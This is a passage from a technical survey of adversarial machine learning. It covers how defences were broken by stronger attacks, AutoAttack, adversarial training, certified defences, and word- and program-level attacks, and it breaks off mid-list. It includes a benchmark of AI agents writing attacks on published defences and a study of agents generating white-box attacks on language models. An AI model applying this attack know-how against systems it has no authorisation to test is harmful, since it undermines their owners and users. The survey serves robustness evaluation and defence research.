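#### Faulty arithmetic and attacks that stopped early

Verma and Swami trained a group of networks that each answer a yes-or-no question, and gave every class its own string of correct answers. The system picks the class whose string is closest to the networks' outputs, so a few wrong answers shouldn't matter. They claimed 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. They also reported nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, which was a clear sign of gradient masking because an attacker can turn every image grey at that ε. Verma and Swami instead took the fall in accuracy as evidence against masking.

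The cause was in the code, which passed each network's raw output through a sigmoid, which squeezes it to between 0 and 1, and then through a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm. In 32-bit arithmetic, a raw output of 20 becomes exactly 1 after the sigmoid, and the computed slope is zero. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm, used the Carlini–Wagner loss and reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts for each, and reduced accuracy to below 5%.

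Another group of networks, by Tianyu Pang and colleagues, had no masking. Training encouraged the networks to disagree about the wrong labels, which was supposed to make them harder to fool together. The designers had tested the defence with several attacks, but three of them were close variants of PGD, with only ten steps of ε/10. Those steps add up to exactly ε, so a pixel that starts at one edge of the allowed range can't get past its original value. The table shows how accuracy at ε = 0.01 fell as Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack.

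| Change to the attack | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original | 5% |
| Several repeats of that attack on the remaining images | 0% |

None of these changes required any insight into the defence. The same study contains further examples of each kind of mistake.

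| Defence | Under the designers' attacks | Under the new attack | Main fault in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Mahalanobis training loss | 24% accuracy | Under 0.5% | Cross-entropy didn't suit a model whose top logit was near 0 and whose others were near −200 |
| Mixup inference, which blends each input with random images | About 57% accuracy | 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence | It averaged finished perturbations instead of averaging the gradient at each step |
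| Sparse Fourier transform, which compresses the image | Over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed | A median of 14.8 changed pixels was enough, compared with 15 for an undefended network | The attacks ignored the compression, although it was fully differentiable |
| Temporal dependency, a detector for speech recognisers | Even attacks without a limit sometimes failed | 100% success, with a median ℓ∞ change of 46 on a 16-bit scale, compared with 41 without the detector | Probably an error in the attack code, which the designers did not release |

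The claim for the sparse Fourier transform defence should have looked doubtful from the start. Changing 25 pixels of a digit can be enough to change which digit a person sees, so no defence could sensibly keep the original label after 55 pixels have changed.

### AutoAttack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. But an automated test could have prevented some of the failures, particularly those caused by short runs and small steps. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published such a test, AutoAttack, in the same year. According to *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing (Talluri, 2026), Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, it gave a lower accuracy than the designers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

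AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD with cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size. It starts with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far.
- **APGD-DLR** runs the same search with a different loss. It divides the gap between the true label's logit and the highest wrong one by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits.
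- **FAB**, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- **Square Attack** uses random search and needs no gradient.

The evaluator supplies the model, the images, the norm and the budget, and doesn't have to choose a step size. The second loss also doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. If the logits are 8, 5 and 2, and 8 belongs to the true label, the ratio is (8 − 5)/(8 − 2), or 3/6. Multiplying every logit by 100, as defensive distillation roughly does, gives 300/600, so the loss doesn't change.

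An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four attacks, the per-image rule that Athalye and colleagues had recommended. The variety of attacks matters more than their number because three variants of PGD tend to fail on the same images.

#### Where it falls short

AutoAttack searches only for a wrong label, and its losses have no term for a separate detector, so many of its examples could resemble the overconfident ones that Roth's detector caught. Randomised defences are also a problem because, when the score varies by chance, Square Attack will keep some useless changes and discard some good ones. Tramèr and colleagues observe that query attacks generally do badly against such defences.

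AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses in ordinary deterministic classifiers. Talluri reports that a later attack, Margin Decomposition, did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The usual margin loss is the highest wrong logit minus the true label's logit, so its gradient is the difference between two gradients. If one is much larger than the other, the attack follows almost only the larger one and may end up at a poor maximum. Talluri calls this problem "imbalanced gradients" and distinguishes it from obfuscated gradients, because the gradient exists and is accurate but leads the search in a poor direction. Margin Decomposition attacks the two terms separately before combining them.

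Even adversarial training, which withstood the attacks in the 2018 study, can mask gradients. TRADES, a widely used form of it, has a loss with two parts. One rewards correct answers on ordinary images, and the other penalises any difference between the model's predictions for an image and for its attacked version. A setting called β determines the weight of the second part. Talluri, Li and colleagues (2025) found that some combinations of β, batch size and learning rate produce models whose masked gradients make them look more robust than they are. The fault depends on the settings, so it doesn't discredit TRADES in general, but knowing how a model was trained isn't enough to establish that it is robust.

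Li and colleagues used the first-order stationarity condition to diagnose the problem. It measures whether an attack has reached a point where following the gradient gives no further gain within the budget. They also found that adding random noise to the training images helped to prevent masking. Talluri's software uses the same condition to screen models before a full test. He reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged had masking, but this figure doesn't measure how many masked models it missed.

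### Defences that change at test time

Most of the defences above are fixed once training ends. An adaptive test-time defence instead runs an optimisation for each new input to try to undo the perturbation before the model gives its answer. Here "adaptive" describes the defence, not the attack. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN were early defences that optimised the input.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined nine adaptive test-time defences and found none significantly better than a static one. Some made the underlying model less robust and slower. This is more damaging than a fall from the claimed accuracy, because many of these defences start from a model that is already robust. An accuracy of 50% under attack means little if the model would have scored 50% without the defence. Croce and colleagues still regard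 the approach as promising, and they added tests for it to the 2019 evaluation guidelines by Carlini's team.

#### Diffusion purification

The best-known recent method of cleaning an input uses a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing random noise a little at a time. The defence adds enough noise to the input to drown out the perturbation, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Early evaluations suggested it was strong.

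Talluri faults those evaluations for using inaccurate gradients for the long chain of cleaning steps and for judging each adversarial image by a single random run. Kassis and colleagues (2025) developed DiffBreak, a tool that computes the gradients correctly. With these gradients and enough random runs, the apparent robustness collapsed. A separate team confirmed the finding with its own system, DiffHammer.

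A single run can mislead even if the attack is sound. If an altered image fools the system on 30% of runs, an evaluator who tries it once has a 70% chance of recording a success for the defence, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has only a 2.8% chance of failing every time. Tramèr and colleagues had found an extreme case in 2020, a classifier so noisy that it misclassified unaltered digits on 5% to 10% of runs.

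The defender can counter this by cleaning the image many times and taking a majority vote. In the example, this would almost always restore the correct label, since 70% of the runs get it right. To beat the vote, the attacker needs a perturbation that works on more than half of the runs, and finding one requires a reliable gradient. The attack by Kassis and colleagues also defeated the majority-vote versions, so repeated submission can't fully explain its success.

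Defense-GAN and the random defences of 2018 had looked strong for much the same reasons.

### Agents that write the attacks

Each of these surveys took experts a lot of work, and new defences appear faster than experts can examine them. Language models that write and run code might do some of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave such models the code of published defences and asked them to produce adversarial images.

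The benchmark has two parts, which Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) described in an earlier version. They searched 612,495 papers for defences with public code and got 51 implementations from 46 papers to work. Most of the others they tried would not run after a few hours of effort. They added 24 defences from a Google course on testing robustness, whose developers had rewritten published methods to make them as easy to analyse as possible. An agent breaks a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half its value on unaltered images, a lenient standard under which a defence that starts at 80% counts as broken at 39%.

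| Agent | Real-world defences broken | Exercise-style defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (earlier version of the benchmark) | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Scores on tidy exercises are therefore a poor guide to performance on research code.

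The earlier version also records where the agents got stuck. They worked in four stages: running the defence, making it differentiable, trying the fast gradient sign method and extending that to an iterative attack. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 through the first stage, 22 through the second, 13 through the third and 11 through the last. For one operation that had no derivative, it invented a gradient that summed the input's pixels, which was useless as a BPDA substitute. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the steps ran but the attack failed, and the agent never found the right remedy.

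No agent broke any of the sixteen defences that used the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't contain. Cost was not an obstacle, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. Surprisingly, giving an agent the paper that described the defence didn't help, and giving it a published attack on that defence made little difference.

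A success on the benchmark doesn't prove the original paper wrong, because the researchers may have run a simplified version of the defence or chosen poor settings. The scores are also dated, because *AutoAdvExBench*'s public results table, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, covers agents built on GPT-4o, o1 and the two Sonnet models, all far behind the leading models of late 2026.

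In *Claudini* (2026), newer agents repeatedly proposed, coded and tested white-box attacks on language models, and produced algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did significantly worse without a library of earlier attacks.

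## Defences that have withstood adaptive attack

Adversarial training is the main practical defence that adaptive attacks have not broken, partly because its designers claimed only moderate robustness for it. Randomised smoothing and formal verification can prove that no perturbation up to a stated size will change the classifier's answer on a particular input, but they cover smaller perturbations or smaller networks than adversarial training does.

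### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Each update of the weights has three steps:

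1. Run PGD against the current network to find a damaging δ for each image in the batch.
2. Hold δ fixed and compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights.
3. Change the weights to lower that loss, then attack the next batch from scratch, because the network has changed.

Holding δ fixed in step 2 is valid if PGD has found the true maximum, because the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the δ that attains it. If the attack is weak, the network learns to resist only weak attacks, as happened with thermometer encoding.

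Adversarial training doesn't rely on hiding the defence or the gradient from the attacker. An attacker with full knowledge of the network will probably run PGD, which the network has already been trained against. This leaves little for an adaptive attack to exploit, and the attacks in the 2018 study could not reduce accuracy below what Mądry's team had claimed.

#### The best results so far

RobustBench, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, is a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. In its 2020 edition, the network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, only three percentage points below the 2018 figure. Three other defences from 2019 and 2020 kept less than 0.3% accuracy.

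Larger networks and artificial training images have since raised the record. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network on 500 million samples, most of them images from a generative model. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report that one of their networks had 56.85% accuracy under PGD when trained on real images alone, and 73.77% when nine-tenths of its training images were artificial.

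*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top RobustBench models for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet use an add-on proposed in *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024). But RobustBench's newest entry dates from 2024, and the leaderboard omits stronger ImageNet results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reached 71.0% robust accuracy with a model of about a billion parameters, trained on about a billion images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang et al., 2025) reports 71.54%.

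| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu, Song and colleagues | 74.97% | 95.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | *MeanSparse* | 75.28% | 93.60% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | *MeanSparse* | 62.12% | 78.80% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* | 71.0% | 83.9% |

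The top CIFAR-10 figure warrants some caution. *MeanSparse* suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, which could also hide gradients. Its designers built an adaptive attack, which reduced the benefit but did not remove it. However, they ran that attack on a small network, and AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence it is testing. *MeanSparse*'s 1.6-point lead over Bartoldson's network is therefore less certain than that network's score of 73.71%.

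#### What it costs

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training against a ten-step attack makes each update take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training their best network, which classifies 32-by-32-pixel images, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, or about four weeks on one H100 chip running at its theoretical speed. Wu, Song and colleagues trained their largest network for 10,000 epochs. If each epoch was 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, the speed they reported implies about 43 hours of training on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

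Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate when nobody is attacking. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the same one. The gap is smaller for the best models, and some methods improve accuracy both with and without an attack. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports such gains from using a diffusion model's internal representations, as well as the images it generates, to guide training.

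Scale alone probably won't close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, after about 10³⁰ operations. They then showed people the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified. Assuming that people would correctly classify every image the network got right, average human accuracy across all the attacked images was 90.46%.

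The researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original object. Some plainly showed a different one, so the "wrong" label was arguably right. Without those 727 images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49%. Only three people, all from the research team, judged the images, but their results suggest that perturbations of 8/255 are already large enough to break the assumption that the true class stays the same.

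#### Changes it was not trained on

The inner maximum in adversarial training covers only the perturbations that the designer chose. Training at 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm never includes changing a single pixel from black to white, although that change has about the same ℓ2 size as changing every value by 8/255.

The billion-parameter ImageNet model had 71.0% accuracy under the ℓ∞ norm it was trained for. UCSC-VLAA's repository for *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* lists 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. At the budgets used, protection therefore carried over well only to ℓ2 attacks. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that small changes to a network's first layers improved its resistance to norms it had not trained on.

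Defences do worse when tested against more kinds of attack. Talluri found that leading models' accuracy was 23.5 percentage points lower under the worst of several kinds of attack than on average across them. He also cites MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. An attacker free to choose any of these attacks and strengths could push accuracy below random guessing. The strongest settings may account for much of that result, but a high score in one norm is still weak evidence of robustness in others.

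### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives an ordinary classifier a provable guarantee of robustness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, 2019) gave the standard version. The system makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common label.

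Suppose the top label comes up with probability at least p₁ and every other label with probability at most p₂. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

can change the answer. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, the number of standard deviations that leaves 1% above it. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the certified radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

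The proof uses the fact that moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. In the worst case, the top label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, a perturbation of size 0.5 could reduce it from 99% to 91%, and one of size 1.16 could reduce it to 50%, at which point the runner-up could be equally likely.

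This proof holds for every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented, so masked gradients can't inflate the result. This defence uses noise to make the proof possible, whereas the random defences of 2018 used it to confuse the attacker.

On ImageNet, Cohen's team certified the correct label for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. Diffusion purification has similar parts but collapsed under better attacks, whereas the robustness reported for the smoothed system is limited to what can be proved from its votes.

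#### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that the answer will stay the same, not that it is right, so a misclassified photograph can have a large certified radius. The guarantee applies only to the vote over noisy copies, so a company that runs the underlying classifier once to save time doesn't have it.

Cohen's team estimated these probabilities from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the team can conclude only that p₁ is at least about 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. A larger σ would raise that limit, but the extra noise would also hide details that the classifier needs.

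The radius of 1.16 covers only small changes when they are spread across a whole image. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by the same amount, the limit is about five brightness levels out of 255. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it is less than one level. Covering the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would take a radius of about 6.1. Rotating a picture or shifting it sideways can easily exceed the radius while leaving its content obvious.

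### Formal verification

A verifier calculates bounds on a network's outputs for all inputs within the perturbation budget, instead of testing a sample of them. It treats each input value as a range, such as 112 to 128 for a pixel at 120 with a budget of eight levels, and works out the range of every unit in turn. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lower bound on the true label's logit is above the upper bound on every other label's, no perturbation within the budget can change the predicted label.

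These ranges are often too wide, because a and b depend on the same pixels and may never reach their extremes together. The verifier then splits the problem into cases, for instance by whether a unit is on or off. With k undecided units there can be 2ᵏ cases, so the computing time grows very quickly.

Leading verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can handle some networks with a few million parameters, but a WideResNet-70-16, a common design for robust CIFAR-10 models, has 267 million. Designers can train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks are much less accurate. In *Certified Training* (2022), Müller, Eckert and colleagues proved robustness at 8/255 for about 35% of CIFAR-10 test images, using a network that classified only about 52% correctly without an attack. Verifiers can also have bugs, and Talluri cites a test called SoundnessBench that revealed some in three established verifiers.

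### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detectors have a poor record. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021), Florian Tramèr proved that a robust detector would imply a robust classifier at half the perturbation distance, which is a general reason to doubt strong claims for detectors.

Take a system that either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and gives every altered version within ε either the correct label or a rejection. From this system, one can build a classifier that never rejects anything:

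1. If the system labels the input, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for something the system accepts, and return the label of whatever turns up.

Suppose an attacker has moved the original image by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, the label it assigns is correct by assumption. If the detector rejects it, the search will find an accepted image, because the original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label must also be correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector was robust at ε.

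The search would take far too long to run, but the proof is still useful for checking claims about detectors. A claim that a detector is 90% robust on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 would imply that a 90% robust classifier exists at 8/255, where the best known model has 75.28%. Tramèr examined 13 published detectors and found that the claims for 11 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best known ones.

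This result doesn't refute those detectors, because such a classifier may exist even though nobody can run it. The proof also assumes that no wrongly accepted input exists within ε, so it doesn't apply to a detector whose weak points exist but are too hard for any attacker to find. A designer who claims this needs evidence that the weak points are that hard to find.

### Can hidden gradients provide security?

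The failures of masked defences suggest that hiding a model's gradient does not make it more robust. Adversarial examples remain within the perturbation budget, and an attacker can find them without using the gradient.

The first premise is true by definition when a defence only masks its gradients. Some defences do a little more. Defensive distillation, for example, made the necessary perturbations somewhat larger. If "robust" means that no adversarial example exists, the conclusion follows from the first premise alone. Security depends on whether anyone can find such an example, so an argument about security needs the second premise.

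The evidence that a classifier can resist plain gradient attacks and still be vulnerable is strong, but it comes from individual cases. Attacks using BPDA, EOT, surrogate models or queries have each succeeded where a plain gradient attack failed. Commercial models are a good test because outsiders can't compute their gradients at all, and the transfer attacks of Zhang and colleagues still often fooled them.

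#### The appeal to computational hardness

Cryptography relies on secrets that exist but are too hard to find. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019), Garg, Jha and colleagues applied this idea to classifiers. They constructed a learning task in which an attacker with unlimited computing power can find adversarial examples, but one with realistic computing power can't without breaking a standard cryptographic assumption.

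One defence requires each input to carry a digital signature that only the holder of a private key can produce. The classifier checks the signature with a public key, so an attacker who alters the input needs a new valid signature. Reading the whole classifier doesn't help the attacker, because the public key can check signatures but not create them.

So the second premise does not hold for every classifier. But the construction gives little support to the defences that have hidden their gradients in practice. Garg's team had to build the hardness into the data, and ordinary photographs carry no signatures. A camera could sign its pictures, but it would also sign a picture of an altered road sign. The team also proved that an attacker on its construction faces a recognised hard problem. Rounding pixels and adding random noise have no such proof, and attackers have repeatedly defeated both.

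#### The appeal to cost

A more modest argument for hiding gradients is that attackers have limited time and money. Withholding information sometimes helps, as it did in the defended version of Magika. Zhang and colleagues also note that images designed to make a model break its rules transfer unreliably between models, unlike images that make it misidentify their contents. Secret weights seem to be a real obstacle to the rule-breaking attacks.

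To slow an attacker down, gradient masking has to add work to every attack they might use, but it usually blocks only one. An attacker with a good surrogate model does no extra work. Where masking does add work, it often adds little. Averaging 25 gradients per step takes about 25 times as much computation, a smaller increase than adding five bits to an encryption key, since each bit doubles the work of trying every key. Much of the work also goes into designing the attack, which one expert can do once and others can reuse.

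Gradient masking can also harm the defender. It inflates the measured accuracy, so the owner doesn't know how weak the model is, and it can make adversarial training less effective, as thermometer encoding did.

Secret weights and query limits avoid this problem because they restrict outsiders without changing the model. The owner can still attack it with full access, report the resulting robust accuracy, and separately estimate how much the restrictions would hinder an attacker.

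## Changes other than faint noise: text, programs and physical objects

Adversarial training and certificates protect a model against changes within a stated norm bound, but an attacker who rewords an email or puts stickers on a road sign has no reason to stay within that bound. The attacker only needs the email to still sell the product, or drivers to still see a stop sign. For images, a norm bound is a convenient but sometimes poor substitute for this requirement.

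### Why a small norm is the wrong test

If a 32-by-32 colour picture with a black left half and a white right half is rotated by 5°, it looks almost the same, but some pixels near the ends of the dividing line switch between black and white. The change has an ℓ∞ size of 1, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255. Its ℓ2 size is about 7, compared with 1.74 for changing every colour value by 8/255.

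Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate each image by up to 30° and shift it by about 10% of its width and height. A 30° rotation is easy to see, but it doesn't change what object the image shows. Trying 775 combinations of rotation and shift per image reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Trying only ten random combinations reduced it to 20% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on ImageNet.

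Gradient attacks did worse than those ten random guesses and left accuracy at about 63% on both datasets. As the angle and shift vary, the loss passes through many low peaks, and the search gets stuck on them. Adversarial training under the ℓ∞ norm didn't help. A CIFAR-10 network trained that way kept 6% accuracy, and a digit network kept 1%, compared with 26% for an ordinary digit network. Engstrom and colleagues raised accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet by training on the worst of ten random transformations and taking a vote over several transformed copies of each input.

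A small norm doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same either. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that removing a few important edges can change what people see in an image. The attacked images inspected by Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that perturbations of 8/255 can do the same. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) questions using norms to measure similarity, and *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes closeness in a norm as neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

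In text, changing a single word can reverse the meaning. Adding "not" to "The film was good" turns a positive review into a negative one, while replacing every word to get "I enjoyed this movie" leaves the meaning much the same.

If a classifier still labels the negated review positive, its prediction is wrong because the true label has changed. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls such inputs "obstinate" adversarial examples. It calls those that fit the usual definition, where only the model's prediction changes, "fickle". Defences against fickle examples may not help with obstinate ones. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) cites a finding that adversarially trained models were vulnerable to obstinate examples. This may be because a model that has learned to ignore small edits also ignores "not".

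A distance computed by a neural network can replace a norm as the limit on a perturbation's size. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which runs the original and perturbed images through a network and compares the normalised activations in its layers, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. But attackers can fool LPIPS too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible perturbations often reversed such metrics' rankings of which of two images was more similar to a third.

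*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers who study a set of permitted changes for security reasons should be able to name at least one realistic situation in which an attacker would be limited to those changes. The realistic limits are different for an email, a program and a road sign.

### Searching for words

PGD can't perturb a sentence directly because words can't change by small numerical steps, the way a pixel value can move from 120 to 121. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, and an attacker with the weights can compute a gradient for those numbers, but following it usually leads to values that don't correspond to any word. Most text attacks therefore search among possible replacements.

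TextFooler, which *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced, is a widely used example. It needs only the model's scores:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the score for the correct label falls. The words with the largest falls matter most.
2. Take the most important word and try synonyms for it, rejecting any that change the sentence too much according to an automatic measure of similarity.
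3. Keep the best replacement and move on to the next word, until the label changes.

If a review has 20 words with 50 synonyms each, there are about 10³⁴ possible versions. The greedy search takes 20 queries to rank the words and at most 50 for each word it replaces, so it needs at most about a thousand queries in total.

Other attacks evolve a population of altered sentences, keeping and recombining the most successful. Some take replacement words from a masked language model, which suggests words to fill a gap in a sentence. Character-level attacks insert, delete or swap letters, or replace them with look-alikes from another alphabet. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) exploits the layout and styling of text, which people see at a glance but a language model may miss.

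### Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

An attack that changes words is a fair test of a classifier only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. Designers of these attacks have usually reported that it is. *Balanced Adversarial Training* cites human tests of TextFooler and a similar attack as evidence that synonym attacks mostly preserve meaning and label, but warns that even subtle wording changes can alter both. The TextFooler test used 100 sentences and two judges per task.

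The wording of the question put to human judges affects the result. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) criticises studies that ask how "similar" two sentences are, because sentences that differ by only a few words can seem similar even when they mean different things. For example, "The film was good" and "The film was not good" would probably be rated as similar. The paper proposes asking whether the meaning is preserved instead.

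In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), volunteers gave the altered texts high similarity scores of 0.86 and 0.89 on two datasets. But when volunteers labelled the altered texts, they chose the correct label only 77% and 84% of the time.

In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people judged more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of films and services. Nine word-level attacks produced the altered reviews, all of which had fooled a classifier. The table shows the share of reviews that people correctly labelled as positive or negative, where guessing would give about 50%.

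| Attack | Method | Labelled correctly by people |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% |
| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5% |
| BERTAttack | Masked language model | 71.1% |
| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8% |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% |
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% |
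| No attack | – | 88.8% |

The differences from the original reviews are statistically significant for the first five attacks but not the last four. BAE and CLARE probably do badly because they use a masked language model, which suggests words that fit the gap, and "bad" fits "The film was ___" as well as "good" does.

Across all nine attacks, people labelled 71.9% of altered reviews correctly and mislabelled the other 28.1%. They also mislabelled 11.2% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the errors. Dyrmishi and colleagues' estimate is too high because they conclude that the attacks changed how people understood the full 28.1%. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked reviews.

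Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) are much more critical in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimating that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed, from four methods, fail to preserve meaning. They had people judge individual word substitutions, then calculated from those judgements how often whole texts would preserve meaning. This standard is stricter because one bad substitution can make a whole text fail. If 40% of substitutions are acceptable and an attack makes four per text, only 2.6% of its texts contain no bad ones. A film review can contain several clumsy words and still be clearly negative, so both studies could be right about what they measured.

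*AdvExpander* (2020) found that people labelled only 71.5% of TextFooler's altered question pairs correctly, mostly because of poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a paper on attacks against language models that review scientific papers, shows two altered versions of one sentence. TextFooler's version mentions "implicit relation discovery" and BERTAttack's mentions "explicit relation discovery", so at least one of them reversed a technical claim.

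Newer attacks have not solved this problem. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o in place of human judges. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original film reviews correctly, but the five attacks compared in the paper scored only 60.6% to 66.2% on its measure of whether altered reviews kept their meaning.

A fraudulent email has to persuade a person after it gets past the filter, so awkward wording can defeat its purpose. If only a program reads the text, as with an automated reviewer, the attacker can ignore how it sounds. In both cases, a success rate that includes texts whose true label has changed overstates the classifier's weakness.

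### Programs and network traffic

A malware detector usually converts each program into a list of features. DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, records which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of possible feature lists the feature space and the set of real objects, here programs, the problem space. A function φ turns a program z into its features x = φ(z). An attacker can compute a change to x that would help evade detection, but generally cannot invert φ to get a program with the new features.

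When a gradient attack changes a classifier's input features directly, the result may not match any program or network connection that could exist. Suppose a detector of malicious traffic records a connection's packet count, total bytes and average bytes per packet as 10, 5,000 and 500. The attack might lower the average to 400 and leave the other two numbers alone. The classifier would accept these numbers as input, but no real connection could produce them.

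The attacker therefore has to edit the program itself, and edits have side effects. Adding a call to a function also means adding its parameters and the libraries it depends on, each of which may change further features. If T stands for the edits, the result is

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effects. The side effects don't follow the gradient, so they may help the attack or spoil it, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

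Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that the edits must satisfy:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain edits. It may be safe to add code, for example, but not to remove any.
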